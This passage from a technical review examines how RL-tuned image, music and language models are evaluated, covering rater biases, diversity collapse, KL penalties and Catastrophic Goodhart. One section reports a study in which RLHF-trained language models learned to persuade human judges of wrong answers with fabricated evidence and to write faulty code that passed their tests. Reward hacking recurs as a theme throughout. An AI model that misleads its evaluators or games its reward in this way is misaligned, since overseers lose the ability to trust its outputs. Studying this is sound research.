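*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares a text-to-image model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to best-of-16 sampling on both preference and variety. Best-of-16 draws sixteen images from the untuned model and keeps the one an automatic picker chooses. Three people labelled images one at a time. Their labels separated the two methods on 96 prompts, favouring the RL model on 59 and best-of-16 on 37. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 per cent of the time.

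The RL model's images were less varied than the untuned model's on 85 per cent of prompts. Among 32 images per prompt, the RL model produced the equivalent of 3.08 clearly different ones, against 4.28 for the untuned model. The gap was smaller among correct images. On the 202 prompts where both models drew at least eight correct images, eight of them were equivalent to 2.19 different ones for the RL model and 2.61 for the untuned model. The raters could not notice this gap because they labelled single images.

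### Showing raters several seeds

In the three-image example, four draws from the untuned model would all be the same image only 7 per cent of the time. A rater who saw a grid of four images from each model would therefore nearly always see variety in the untuned model's grid and none in the tuned model's.

*It's Never Too Late* (2026), which tries to restore variety by adjusting the starting noise, uses this design. Participants saw two-by-two grids and chose the one with "higher variety". The study used 80 single-object prompts and collected ten answers for each pairing. When participants judge only variety, however, images that don't match the prompt count in a grid's favour.

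*T-DIG* (2026) handles this better. Its test set has 405 requests for variety in a particular respect, which 58 people wrote while using an image generator. Other people scored sets of four images from 1 to 10, once for how much the images varied in that respect and once for how well they matched the prompt. *T-DIG* reports how often its method produced the more varied set, and how often that set also matched the prompt at least as well. The difference between these two rates is how often the extra variety came with a poorer match.

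Larger sets of images give raters more evidence but can make a study look bigger than it is. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), raters compared sets of eight images of a single concept, such as an apple. They compared each pair of models ten times per concept, using sets drawn from only 20 images per model. Each image therefore appeared in about four of the ten sets, so the ten comparisons provide much less information than ten independent ones would.

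Sets of images are less suitable for judging quality. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* that a participant can judge a whole set by one image in it. Raters might therefore mark down a varied set for one malformed hand and prefer the set from a collapsed model that repeats one decent picture. This is another reason to ask about quality with single pairs and use grids only for variety.

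Even a grid doesn't help if raters have nothing suitable to compare it with. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) distinguishes faults visible in one image, such as garbled text that nobody requested, from drift that becomes clear only beside the untuned model's output for the same prompt. The paper uses this distinction to design automatic penalties, but it matters for human studies too. If two fine-tuned models have drifted in the same direction, raters who compare only those two won't see the drift.

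### When raters share the reward model's bias

Reward models are trained on people's choices, and the raters in a later study may share those people's biases. If both groups favour strong contrast, a generator that learns to exaggerate contrast will earn a higher reward and raters will prefer its images, so their preference adds little independent evidence that the model has improved.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the goal. A preference for contrast is part of the goal if developers only want pictures that people choose at a glance, but it is a source of error if they want realistic pictures or pictures that people will still like after a careful look.

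*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) measured one such bias in people, reward models and generators. In the human study, 47 people ranked 20 sets of four faces, believing that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. They later rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, which should be about equally realistic. Participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, both when the instructions asked about image fidelity or quality (p = 0.0018) and when they asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). This bias was smaller with the fidelity or quality wording (p = 0.028 for the difference).

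The team also simulated a leaderboard from these rankings. Attractive generated faces led less attractive real ones by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points. The two leads aren't directly comparable, because the attractiveness gap was 34 points in the first case and 10 in the second. Still, the first result shows that people can rank generated images above real photographs when they think they are judging generation quality.

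Mannering and colleagues tested reward models by editing 100 face images, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and measuring the effect on the scores. The table covers five models trained on human preferences, including MPS and HPSv3, a newer model in the HPS series.

| Reward model | Correlation between score and attractiveness edit | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
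| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Some edits may have produced cleaner images than others. But HPSv3's scores also had a 0.35 correlation with attractiveness on each of two sets of real photographs. ImageReward may be less affected because its annotation instructions emphasised fidelity and prompt match over personal taste.

Generators trained on these scores acquire the same bias. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, and a smaller face generator on PickScore, for three epochs each. Predicted attractiveness rose in both, and the faces became younger and more female. In another test, they kept the generator fixed and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the predicted attractiveness of images from PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87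 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Nobody in this work voted on the fine-tuned models' pictures, so it doesn't directly show a biased generator winning a biased study, but each part of the explanation has support. The last example suggests asking raters a separate question about prompt match as a safeguard. They would probably notice the wrong kind of face, even if they liked the picture.

Reward models can disagree about colour and composition. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of an image. They used nine reward models to choose the best and worst of several candidates, then trained generators to prefer the best ones. HPSv2 favoured bright light, intricate compositions and vivid colours, while PickScore favoured the opposite. Yuan and colleagues attribute the biases to differences in the reward models' training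 data.

HPSv2 and PickScore were both trained on human choices, so "human bias" is too broad a term for the biases they learned. Researchers have to check whether their own raters share the particular bias in the reward they used.

The effect also depends on the generator. BrushNet, which already produces vivid images, scored 79.4 before training on one benchmark judged by GPT-4. Training on HPSv2's choices barely changed the score (79.9), while PickScore's choices raised it to 82.7. FLUX.1 Fill, whose images are plainer, scored 83.9 before training, 84.2 with PickScore's choices and slightly higher, 84.7, with HPSv2's. An earlier version of the work, *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), describes BrushNet's images after HPSv2 training as too bright, too detailed and apparently at odds with human taste, but calls FLUX.1 Fill's pleasing.

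People may like slightly richer colours but dislike heavy saturation. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a model trained on HPSv2 kept gaining reward while its images became severely over-saturated from around step 160. Raters would probably reject those images, as voters rejected the over-trained video models of Ye and colleagues, but they might have approved of a checkpoint from well before step 160, when the colours were only richer. Shared bias is probably most misleading at that earlier stage, and a study that follows several checkpoints is more likely to expose it.

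Reward models can also have biases that many people who read the prompt would not share. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) used HPSv3 to compare real photographs that were deliberately unattractive in lighting, colour or composition with clean images generated from prompts that left out that style. HPSv3 strongly favoured the clean images, even though it scored both against a prompt that specified the unattractive style. Such prompts are useful in a preference study because a model that has learned to polish every image will visibly fail to follow them.

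### When people approve more wrong answers

The clearest evidence that reward training can make people worse judges comes from language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured people's mistakes directly by using tasks with known correct answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is reward fine-tuning in which the reward imitates human judgements.

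In one task, a 7B model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, who could also read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a 7B model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Each task had 250 questions. Participants in both tasks earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

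The team trained the question-answering model on two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other came from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. The programming reward checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate of human judgements | Wrong outputs that people approved |
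|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. On the first task, people ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. On the programming task, people spent slightly longer on outputs from after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of participants, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people weren't responsible for the increase. Models trained on true correctness became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause rather than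 reinforcement learning itself.

The fine-tuned models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests participants wrote.

The models were small and the time limits tight, so the error rates shouldn't be applied to other settings. Much of an image's quality is also visible at once, and there is often no hidden correct answer. The nearest equivalent is a fault that takes effort to find, such as a misspelt word, a missing object or an impossible shadow. The animation study described earlier reports how often people agreed with the automatic judges, but not how often they approved faulty animations before and after training.

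An image study could include that measurement. Experts would first inspect a sample of both models' images without a time limit and mark the faults. Ordinary raters would then judge the same images at normal speed. If the raters missed more faults in the fine-tuned model's images than in the other model's, the fine-tuned model's win rate would overstate its quality.

### A listening test on piano music

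People's approval of a lightly trained model is weak evidence of what happens after heavier training. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) fine-tuned a small model that writes piano music as a sequence of notes. A program turned the notes into audio, and the reward was an automatic prediction of how much people would enjoy ten seconds of it. They trained the model for 200 iterations with a KL penalty.

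Fourteen researchers from a computer science department rated unlabelled excerpts in random order on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from about 4.1 for the original model to 5.3 for the tuned one. The estimated gain was 1.22 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.61 to 1.83, p = 0.002). The team removed eight ratings linked to prompts for which the original model had produced silence, so avoiding silence did not contribute to the tuned model's gain.

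The interval may be too narrow because all the excerpts came from the same 15 prompts, and the published formula allows for differences between listeners but not between prompts. A few lucky excerpts could therefore account for some of the gain.

Jonason and colleagues also trained for 1,000 iterations on the same reward, with and without the penalty. The longer training raised predicted enjoyment further but made the music much more alike. Averaging the notes of 1,000 outputs revealed distinct patterns, which means that many pieces used the same notes at the same points. The study's listeners liked a mildly tuned model but didn't hear these ones, so their ratings don't show that people approve of a collapsed model.

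Listeners who heard one excerpt at a time might have liked the collapsed models just as much, or they might have disliked them if the reward had stopped tracking enjoyment by then. There is some reason to suspect the latter, because even the mildly tuned model often received higher predicted ratings than recordings of professional pianists. Playing four excerpts from each model in a row, and asking listeners about both enjoyment and variety, would distinguish these possibilities.

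### When the metric is wrong

A disagreement can also mean that the raters are right. Stein and colleagues compared automatic metrics with 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 paid participants. Participants judged whether images were real or came from one of 41 generators, each trained on one of four datasets. A generator scored better if it fooled them more often.

Diffusion models generally produced the most realistic images by this measure, although on faces they only matched the other leading types. But FID often ranked them below GANs, an older type of generator. Stein and colleagues found that differences in diversity didn't explain this. They attribute much of the problem to Inception-v3, the object-recognition network behind FID. In pictures of bedrooms it relied mainly on a single object, and in portraits it often relied most on parts of the image outside the face. Replacing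 it with DINOv2 made the distances agree with human judgements.

The same weakness could affect measurements of drift from the untuned model, where FID might overstate or understate the change that viewers see. Computing drift with both networks is an easy way to check. Passaro and colleagues did this for four published algorithms at a similar reward and got the same ranking from both networks, so their conclusion about drift doesn't depend on Inception-v3.

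Scores for specific skills can mislead too. *GDRO* (2026) compares three ways to train a generator to render text, with a text-recognition program as the reward. The program scored the three methods differently, but 21 people who compared 20 sets of images per method mostly called text accuracy a tie. According to the paper, the actual accuracy was almost the same, and some models had raised their scores by making the lettering large and easy for the program to read, which lost detail elsewhere. People can overlook a wrong letter, so checking the text letter by letter would be stronger evidence than the vote. The raters' verdict does fit the visible change in the pictures, though.

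Diversity metrics also need checking against human judgment. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* treats raters' comparisons of image sets as the ground truth and finds a gap between the raters' rankings and those of automatic metrics. If a diversity score falls but raters who see grids of images notice no difference, the score may reflect details that don't matter to users.

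### Combining the two results

The table combines a blinded comparison against the reference model with a measurement of diversity between seeds. "Preferred" means the fine-tuned model won by more than the margin of error. "Not preferred" covers both ties and losses, which support different verdicts. "Diversity kept" means any fall in diversity, measured with the same guidance for both models, is no larger than the variation between training runs.

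| Result | Competing explanations | Verdict it supports | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, diversity kept | The images improved; raters share a bias with the reward model; faulty images inflate the diversity score | Probably a real improvement, with no sign of collapse | Ask about fidelity and prompt match separately, include prompts for plain or unattractive images, and have experts check for faults that raters missed |
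| Preferred, diversity lost | The model repeats a few good images; it lost mainly faulty images; the diversity metric responds to details that users ignore | Better single images, but probable diversity collapse; this is reward hacking only if variety was part of the goal | Show grids from several seeds, and measure diversity only among images that pass a quality check |
| Not preferred, diversity kept | The model exploits the reward through artefacts or style; the study is too small; the gain is in a skill that raters weren't asked about | After a clear loss, reward hacking without collapse; after a tie, no verdict | Add independent comparisons, ask about each quality separately, and repeat the vote with earlier checkpoints |
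| Not preferred, diversity lost | Training went too far; the model settled on images that people dislike; the training run was unstable | After a clear loss, reward hacking and collapse; after a tie, collapse with no demonstrated benefit | Compare checkpoints from the start of training to see whether preference rose before it fell, and repeat the run with another training seed |

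## How a KL penalty holds the model near the original

The lemma by Jena and colleagues shows that if training only maximises expected reward, the best possible model produces a single image for each prompt. A KL penalty changes that optimum by subtracting an amount from the reward that grows as the fine-tuned model's images become less typical of the reference model. The weight β sets the size of the penalty.

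### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt, training with the penalty maximises

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model draws image $x$. The KL divergence compares how likely each image is under the two models, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and averages it over the fine-tuned model's images. It is zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

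The optimum is the reference distribution, reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Passaro and colleagues call this an exponential tilt and derive it with the calculus of variations. A shorter derivation rearranges the objective:

1. Putting both terms under one sum gives $J(p)=-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\dfrac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$.
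2. The denominator equals $Z\,p^*(x)$. Substituting this gives $J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$.
3. The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only if $p=p^*$. So $p^*$ is the only optimum.

This requires $Z$ to be finite, which is true of any reward with an upper limit.

Dividing the formula for one image by the formula for another shows how training changes their relative frequency:

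$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Two images with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. If the reference model generates image $b$ a million times as often as image $a$, then $a$ needs a reward lead of $\beta\ln(10^6)$, or about 13.8β, to become equally common. An image that the reference model never generates keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. The penalty therefore guards against strange images that happen to score well, because they start out so rare that a moderate reward can't make them common.

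The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Fine-tuning with DRaFT raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's HPSv2 score from about 0.27 to 0.35, a gain of 0.08. With β = 1, scoring 0.08 higher than another image would multiply an image's frequency relative to that other image by only 1.08, so the penalty would prevent almost all change. With β = 0.01, the same difference would multiply it by about 3,000.

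GRPO complicates this further because it divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group, so the penalty's effective weight relative to the raw reward is β times that standard deviation. If the images for a prompt become more alike and their rewards converge, the standard deviation falls and a fixed β holds the model less tightly.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model draws four types of image for a prompt, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. At the optimum, the probability of each type is its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$, the sum of these products over all four types.

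| Type | Reference probability | Reward | Weight, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.2 | Optimum, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 | 0.578 | 0.4 × 148.4 = 59.37 | 0.938 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 × 1.649 = 0.495 | 0.263 | 0.3 × 12.18 = 3.65 | 0.058 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.106 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 1.882 | 1 | Z = 63.32 | 1 |

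The mean reward at β = 1 is 0.578 × 1 + 0.263 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The effective number of types is the exponential of the entropy, which is the Vendi formula with probabilities in place of eigenvalue shares.

| | Mean reward | Effective number of types | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.71 | 2.9 | 0.08 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.3 | 0.68 |
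| Only type A | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

At β = 1, a model that drew only type A would score 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 on the full objective, far below the optimum's 0.63 and the reference model's 0.55. At β = 0.2, it would score 0.82, compared with 0.83 for the optimum. The penalty still keeps complete collapse from being optimal, but the gap is so small that a slightly inaccurate training run could end in collapse.

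### What training computes in practice

The probability that a diffusion model generates a particular image is hard to compute. The sampler passes through many noisy versions of the image, and many paths can lead to the same result, so an exact calculation would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Language models don't have this problem because their output is the whole sequence of sampled tokens, so only one path leads to each output.

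*DPOK* therefore penalises an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_T$ is the starting noise, $x_0$ is the finished image, and $p_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model. The right-hand side is the KL divergence between whole paths. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The starting noise adds nothing to the divergence because both models draw it from the same distribution.

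The chain rule for KL divergence splits the same quantity in another way:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{images})+\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths that end at }x_0)\big]$$

The last term can't be negative, so the divergence between images can't exceed the divergence between paths.

Each step is easy to calculate. The sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian distribution, whose mean $\mu$ comes from the network and whose standard deviation $\sigma_t$ is the same for both models. For two such Gaussians,

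$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}=w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise each network predicts and $w_t$ depends only on the step. During training, the program gives the same noisy image to the fine-tuned network and a frozen copy of the original, and penalises the squared difference between their predictions. Flow models predict a velocity instead of the noise, but the calculation is much the same.

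Most implementations simplify this. Jena and colleagues leave out the weights $w_t$. *DPOK* drops one term of the exact gradient to speed up training. Passaro and colleagues point out that some newer methods add fresh noise to finished images and compare the predictions on those, instead of along the sampler's own path, and choose the weights by rule of thumb. A paper's "KL penalty" may therefore be only loosely related to the divergence in the objective, and the same β can mean different things in different papers.

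### Paying for changes that nobody can see

The bound also penalises changes to the path that leave the finished images unchanged. Suppose a sampler has two steps. The first makes a rough sketch of a cat that faces left or right with equal probability. The second reverses the cat's direction 10 per cent of the time in the reference model and 40 per cent of the time after fine-tuning.

Both models still draw half their cats facing left, so the KL divergence between images is zero. But the divergence at the second step is

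$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx0.31$$

so the objective falls by 0.31β without any change that a viewer could notice.

In theory, penalizing paths instead of final images doesn't change where training ends up. Changing the paths but not the images increases the penalty without raising the reward, so the best model keeps the reference model's mixture of paths for each finished image. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses diffusion models to choose actions rather than generate images, states the general result that the optimum under a penalty on paths is also optimal under a penalty on final outputs.

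That result holds only if the starting noise carries no information about the final output. Otherwise, some starting noise would lead to better images, and the ideal model would start from it more often, but training can't change how often each noise sample is drawn. Adjoint Matching, another fine-tuning method, chooses its noise schedule to remove this dependence. Real training also doesn't reach the optimum, so part of the penalty may limit useful changes without protecting any variety.

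### Faults and mismatches in the reference model

The exponential tilt starts from the reference model's probabilities, so it preserves that model's faults along with its variety. If one picture in five has a malformed hand and the reward doesn't depend on hands, the optimum has the same proportion at every β. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their method, which rewards images for staying close to the reference distribution.

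If the reward favours a fault, the KL penalty can only limit how much more common the fault becomes. In the example described earlier, HPSv2 scored a flawed picture of a handbag and a toaster at 0.290 and a clean one at 0.227. Suppose 20 per cent of a reference model's pictures are like the flawed one and the rest are like the clean one. The optimum raises the flawed share to 32 per cent at β = 0.1 and to 99 per cent at β = 0.01. No value of β brings it below 20 per cent, because the penalty can't correct the direction of the reward's error.

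The opposite problem, which Jena and colleagues call reference mismatch, arises when people want something the reference model rarely draws. Suppose developers want watercolours, which make up 1 per cent of the reference model's output. A model that draws only watercolours, with all their original variety, has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. So does a model that keeps every style but draws only the most common compositions, which together make up 1 per cent of the reference model's output. The penalty is the same for both, although the first may be exactly what the developers wanted and the second has lost most of its variety.

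### Composition and detail

Jena and colleagues also object that the penalty treats all denoising steps alike, even though the early steps mostly determine the composition and the later ones add detail. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional "image" whose value is close to +1 or −1 with equal probability.

A simplified version with only two possible values, +1 and −1, shows the effect. Adding noise shrinks both values towards zero and blurs them. When they have shrunk to ±0.1, a noisy value of 0.1 is almost equally likely to have come from either, with odds of 1.02 to 1 in favour of +1. The next denoising steps can therefore still lead to +1 or −1. When the values have shrunk only to ±0.9, the odds are about 5,000 to 1 that a noisy value of 0.9 came from +1. The choice is settled by then, and the remaining steps only refine the value.

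They conclude that a penalty meant to protect variety should be strong in the early steps and weak in the later ones, where it mostly prevents the model from learning the preferred style. They consider an even penalty reasonable for a language model, because every token is part of the response.

The size of the KL divergence supports this objection. If the reference model uses ten compositions equally often and the fine-tuned model uses only one of them, but keeps all the variation in detail, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Small changes in detail can increase the divergence much more because an image contains so many numbers. Shifting 100,000 independent values by a tenth of their standard deviation adds 0.005 nats for each, or 500 in total. A β small enough to allow a new texture or colour palette may therefore be far too small to prevent the loss of nine compositions out of ten.

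Uneven weights also generally change the optimum, because the sum over steps equals the divergence between paths only if each step has its proper weight. The change may be worthwhile, but the exponential tilt would no longer describe the result.

Jena and colleagues' penalty also acted unevenly. Gradients of the reward and the penalty passed only through the last denoising step, so the penalty constrained detail directly and composition only indirectly, through the network that all steps share. Their runs may understate how well a penalty on every step would protect composition.

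### When extreme rewards are not rare enough

The penalty relies on strange, high-scoring outputs being so rare in the reference model that making them common adds more penalty than reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this condition does not always hold. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

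They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{st}\,\Pr(U>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every }s>0$$

which means that the chance of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. For such a reward, a model can achieve any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

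The proof constructs such a model:

1. Choose a high threshold $t$ and the desired gain in reward $c$.
2. Scale up the probability of all outputs with rewards above $t$ by the same factor, until their total probability is $c/t$. Scale down all other outputs slightly to compensate.
3. The outputs above the threshold have rewards of at least $t$, so they contribute at least $(c/t)\times t=c$ to the average.
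4. The divergence is at most about $\dfrac{c}{t}\ln\dfrac{1}{\Pr(U>t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

The table applies this to a gain of at least 10 points. The reference model's chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ in the power-law case and $e^{-t}$ in the exponential case.

| Threshold | New share of outputs above it | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
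|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

In the last row of the power-law case, the model behaves like the reference model 99.99 per cent of the time, and its whole gain in reward comes from the remaining one output in 10,000. If errors in the reward model cause those extreme scores, and true value has a light tail, the average true value hardly changes. The reward's power-law tail also makes $Z$ infinite, so the objective has no maximum at any β.

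This outcome doesn't meet the strict definition of reward hacking, because the model ends up about as good as the reference model instead of worse. A blinded study would probably show a tie, and diversity metrics would hardly change.

The theorem allows the error to depend on true value, but it requires the reward to depend only on the finished output and each choice by the model to determine what comes next. Image generation meets both conditions in *DPOK*'s formulation, where the model's choice at each step is the next noisy image. The reward must also be able to reach extreme values. GenEval and text-accuracy scores run from 0 to 1, so the theorem can't apply to them in its strict form. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards to prevent the problem.

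The proof also shows only that such models exist, not that training finds them. A policy-gradient method learns from images it has sampled, so it is unlikely to encounter an output with a probability of one in a billion. Backpropagation through the reward could reach such an output more easily, because it follows the reward's gradient from ordinary images toward higher-scoring ones.

With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error is also independent of true value, the penalty works well, because the factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ separates into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, and true value rises as if there were no error. For example, if both are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at β = 0.5 raises the proxy by 4 points, 2 of which are true value. As β falls, true value rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues state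 this result for light tails in general, but the published proof assumes part of its conclusion. The separation argument works if the tails fall faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's do.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the team thinks real reward models violate it. They give an example in which optimisation fails even though the error averages zero at every level of true value. True value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward has a normally distributed error with a variance of 4 when true value is between −1 and 1, and no error outside that range. The highest rewards then come mainly from mediocre outputs with large errors, because those are far more common than exceptional outputs. With strong optimisation, average true value levels off. The paper gives the limit as 0, though it appears to be 1, the top of the range with errors.

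Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for language, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. The team also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. For these models, heavy tails are therefore less pressing than errors that depend on true value. The team did not test image rewards.

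### Forward KL and DDRL

The penalty described so far is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the fine-tuned model's images and is high if that model generates images that the reference model rarely generates. The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p)$, averages over the reference model's images and is high if the fine-tuned model stops generating images that the reference model often generates.

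| Fine-tuned model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| Only type A | 0.92 | Infinite |
| Original mixture, but 10% of images are a new kind of artefact | Infinite | 0.11 |

Forward KL preserves variety better than reverse KL but penalizes new kinds of faults less. Studies of offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns actions from recorded data, describe the same trade-off. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the common terms "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) shows that if the data contain two separate groups of good actions, a policy trained with forward KL can cover both but also choose many bad actions in between. This happens partly because a simple policy can't represent two separate groups, so it may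 be less of a problem for image generators, which can.

Ye and colleagues nevertheless blame reverse KL for reward hacking in diffusion models. Training pushes the sampler towards noisy images unlike those the reference model was trained on. The reference model's predictions are unreliable there, so staying close to them does little to prevent reward hacking. The difference at each step can also stay small while the sampling path gradually drifts away from the reference model's. In one of their runs, noise textures appeared in the videos even though the measured KL had levelled off.

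That observation may have a simpler explanation, because a stable KL divergence can still be large. At a divergence of 20 nats, all of the fine-tuned model's outputs can be of a kind that the reference model produces once in 485 million attempts.

DDRL replaces the reverse KL penalty with a forward one, computed on its fixed set of real or generated examples. Apart from a constant and the weights of the steps, this forward KL is the ordinary diffusion training loss, so training doesn't need a copy of the reference model in memory. Real examples can also pull the model away from the reference model's faults, which examples generated by that model would preserve.

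*DPOK* had already tried a related penalty, also computed only on the pretrained model's images, in its supervised comparison method. The penalty adds a constant to each image's training weight. With a constant of 2, weights of 3 and 1 become 5 and 3, so training moves closer to plain imitation of the original model.

Swapping one divergence for the other changes the optimum. With an ordinary reward and a forward KL penalty, it becomes

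$$p(x)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{m-r(x)}$$

where $m$ is the number, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the four-type example at β = 0.2, this gives a mean reward of 0.89 and 1.8 effective types, against 0.97 and 1.3 for reverse KL. But raising β to 0.34 under reverse KL lowers its mean reward to 0.89 too, and its effective number of types is then also 1.8. At equal reward, forward KL has no advantage in variety in this example.

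To recover the exponential tilt, Ye and colleagues replace the reward with a transformed version:

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-e^{-(r(x)-C)/\beta}\big]-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p),\qquad C=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\big]$$

The transformation reduces the probability of low-reward images just enough to give $p^*(x)=p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{(r(x)-C)/\beta}$. If the examples come from the reference model, this distribution is also the optimum under the ordinary KL penalty. Any advantage of DDRL would then have to come from how training approaches that optimum.

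The algorithm they trained uses the group-normalised reward instead of the transformed one, to keep its reward scale comparable with that of other methods. The proof therefore doesn't cover this algorithm, whose optimum should be closer to the formula with $m$. Voters preferred DDRL's videos to those of a method with a reverse KL penalty, but the theory doesn't establish that the direction of the KL divergence was the reason.

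## What the KL penalty costs and what it preserves

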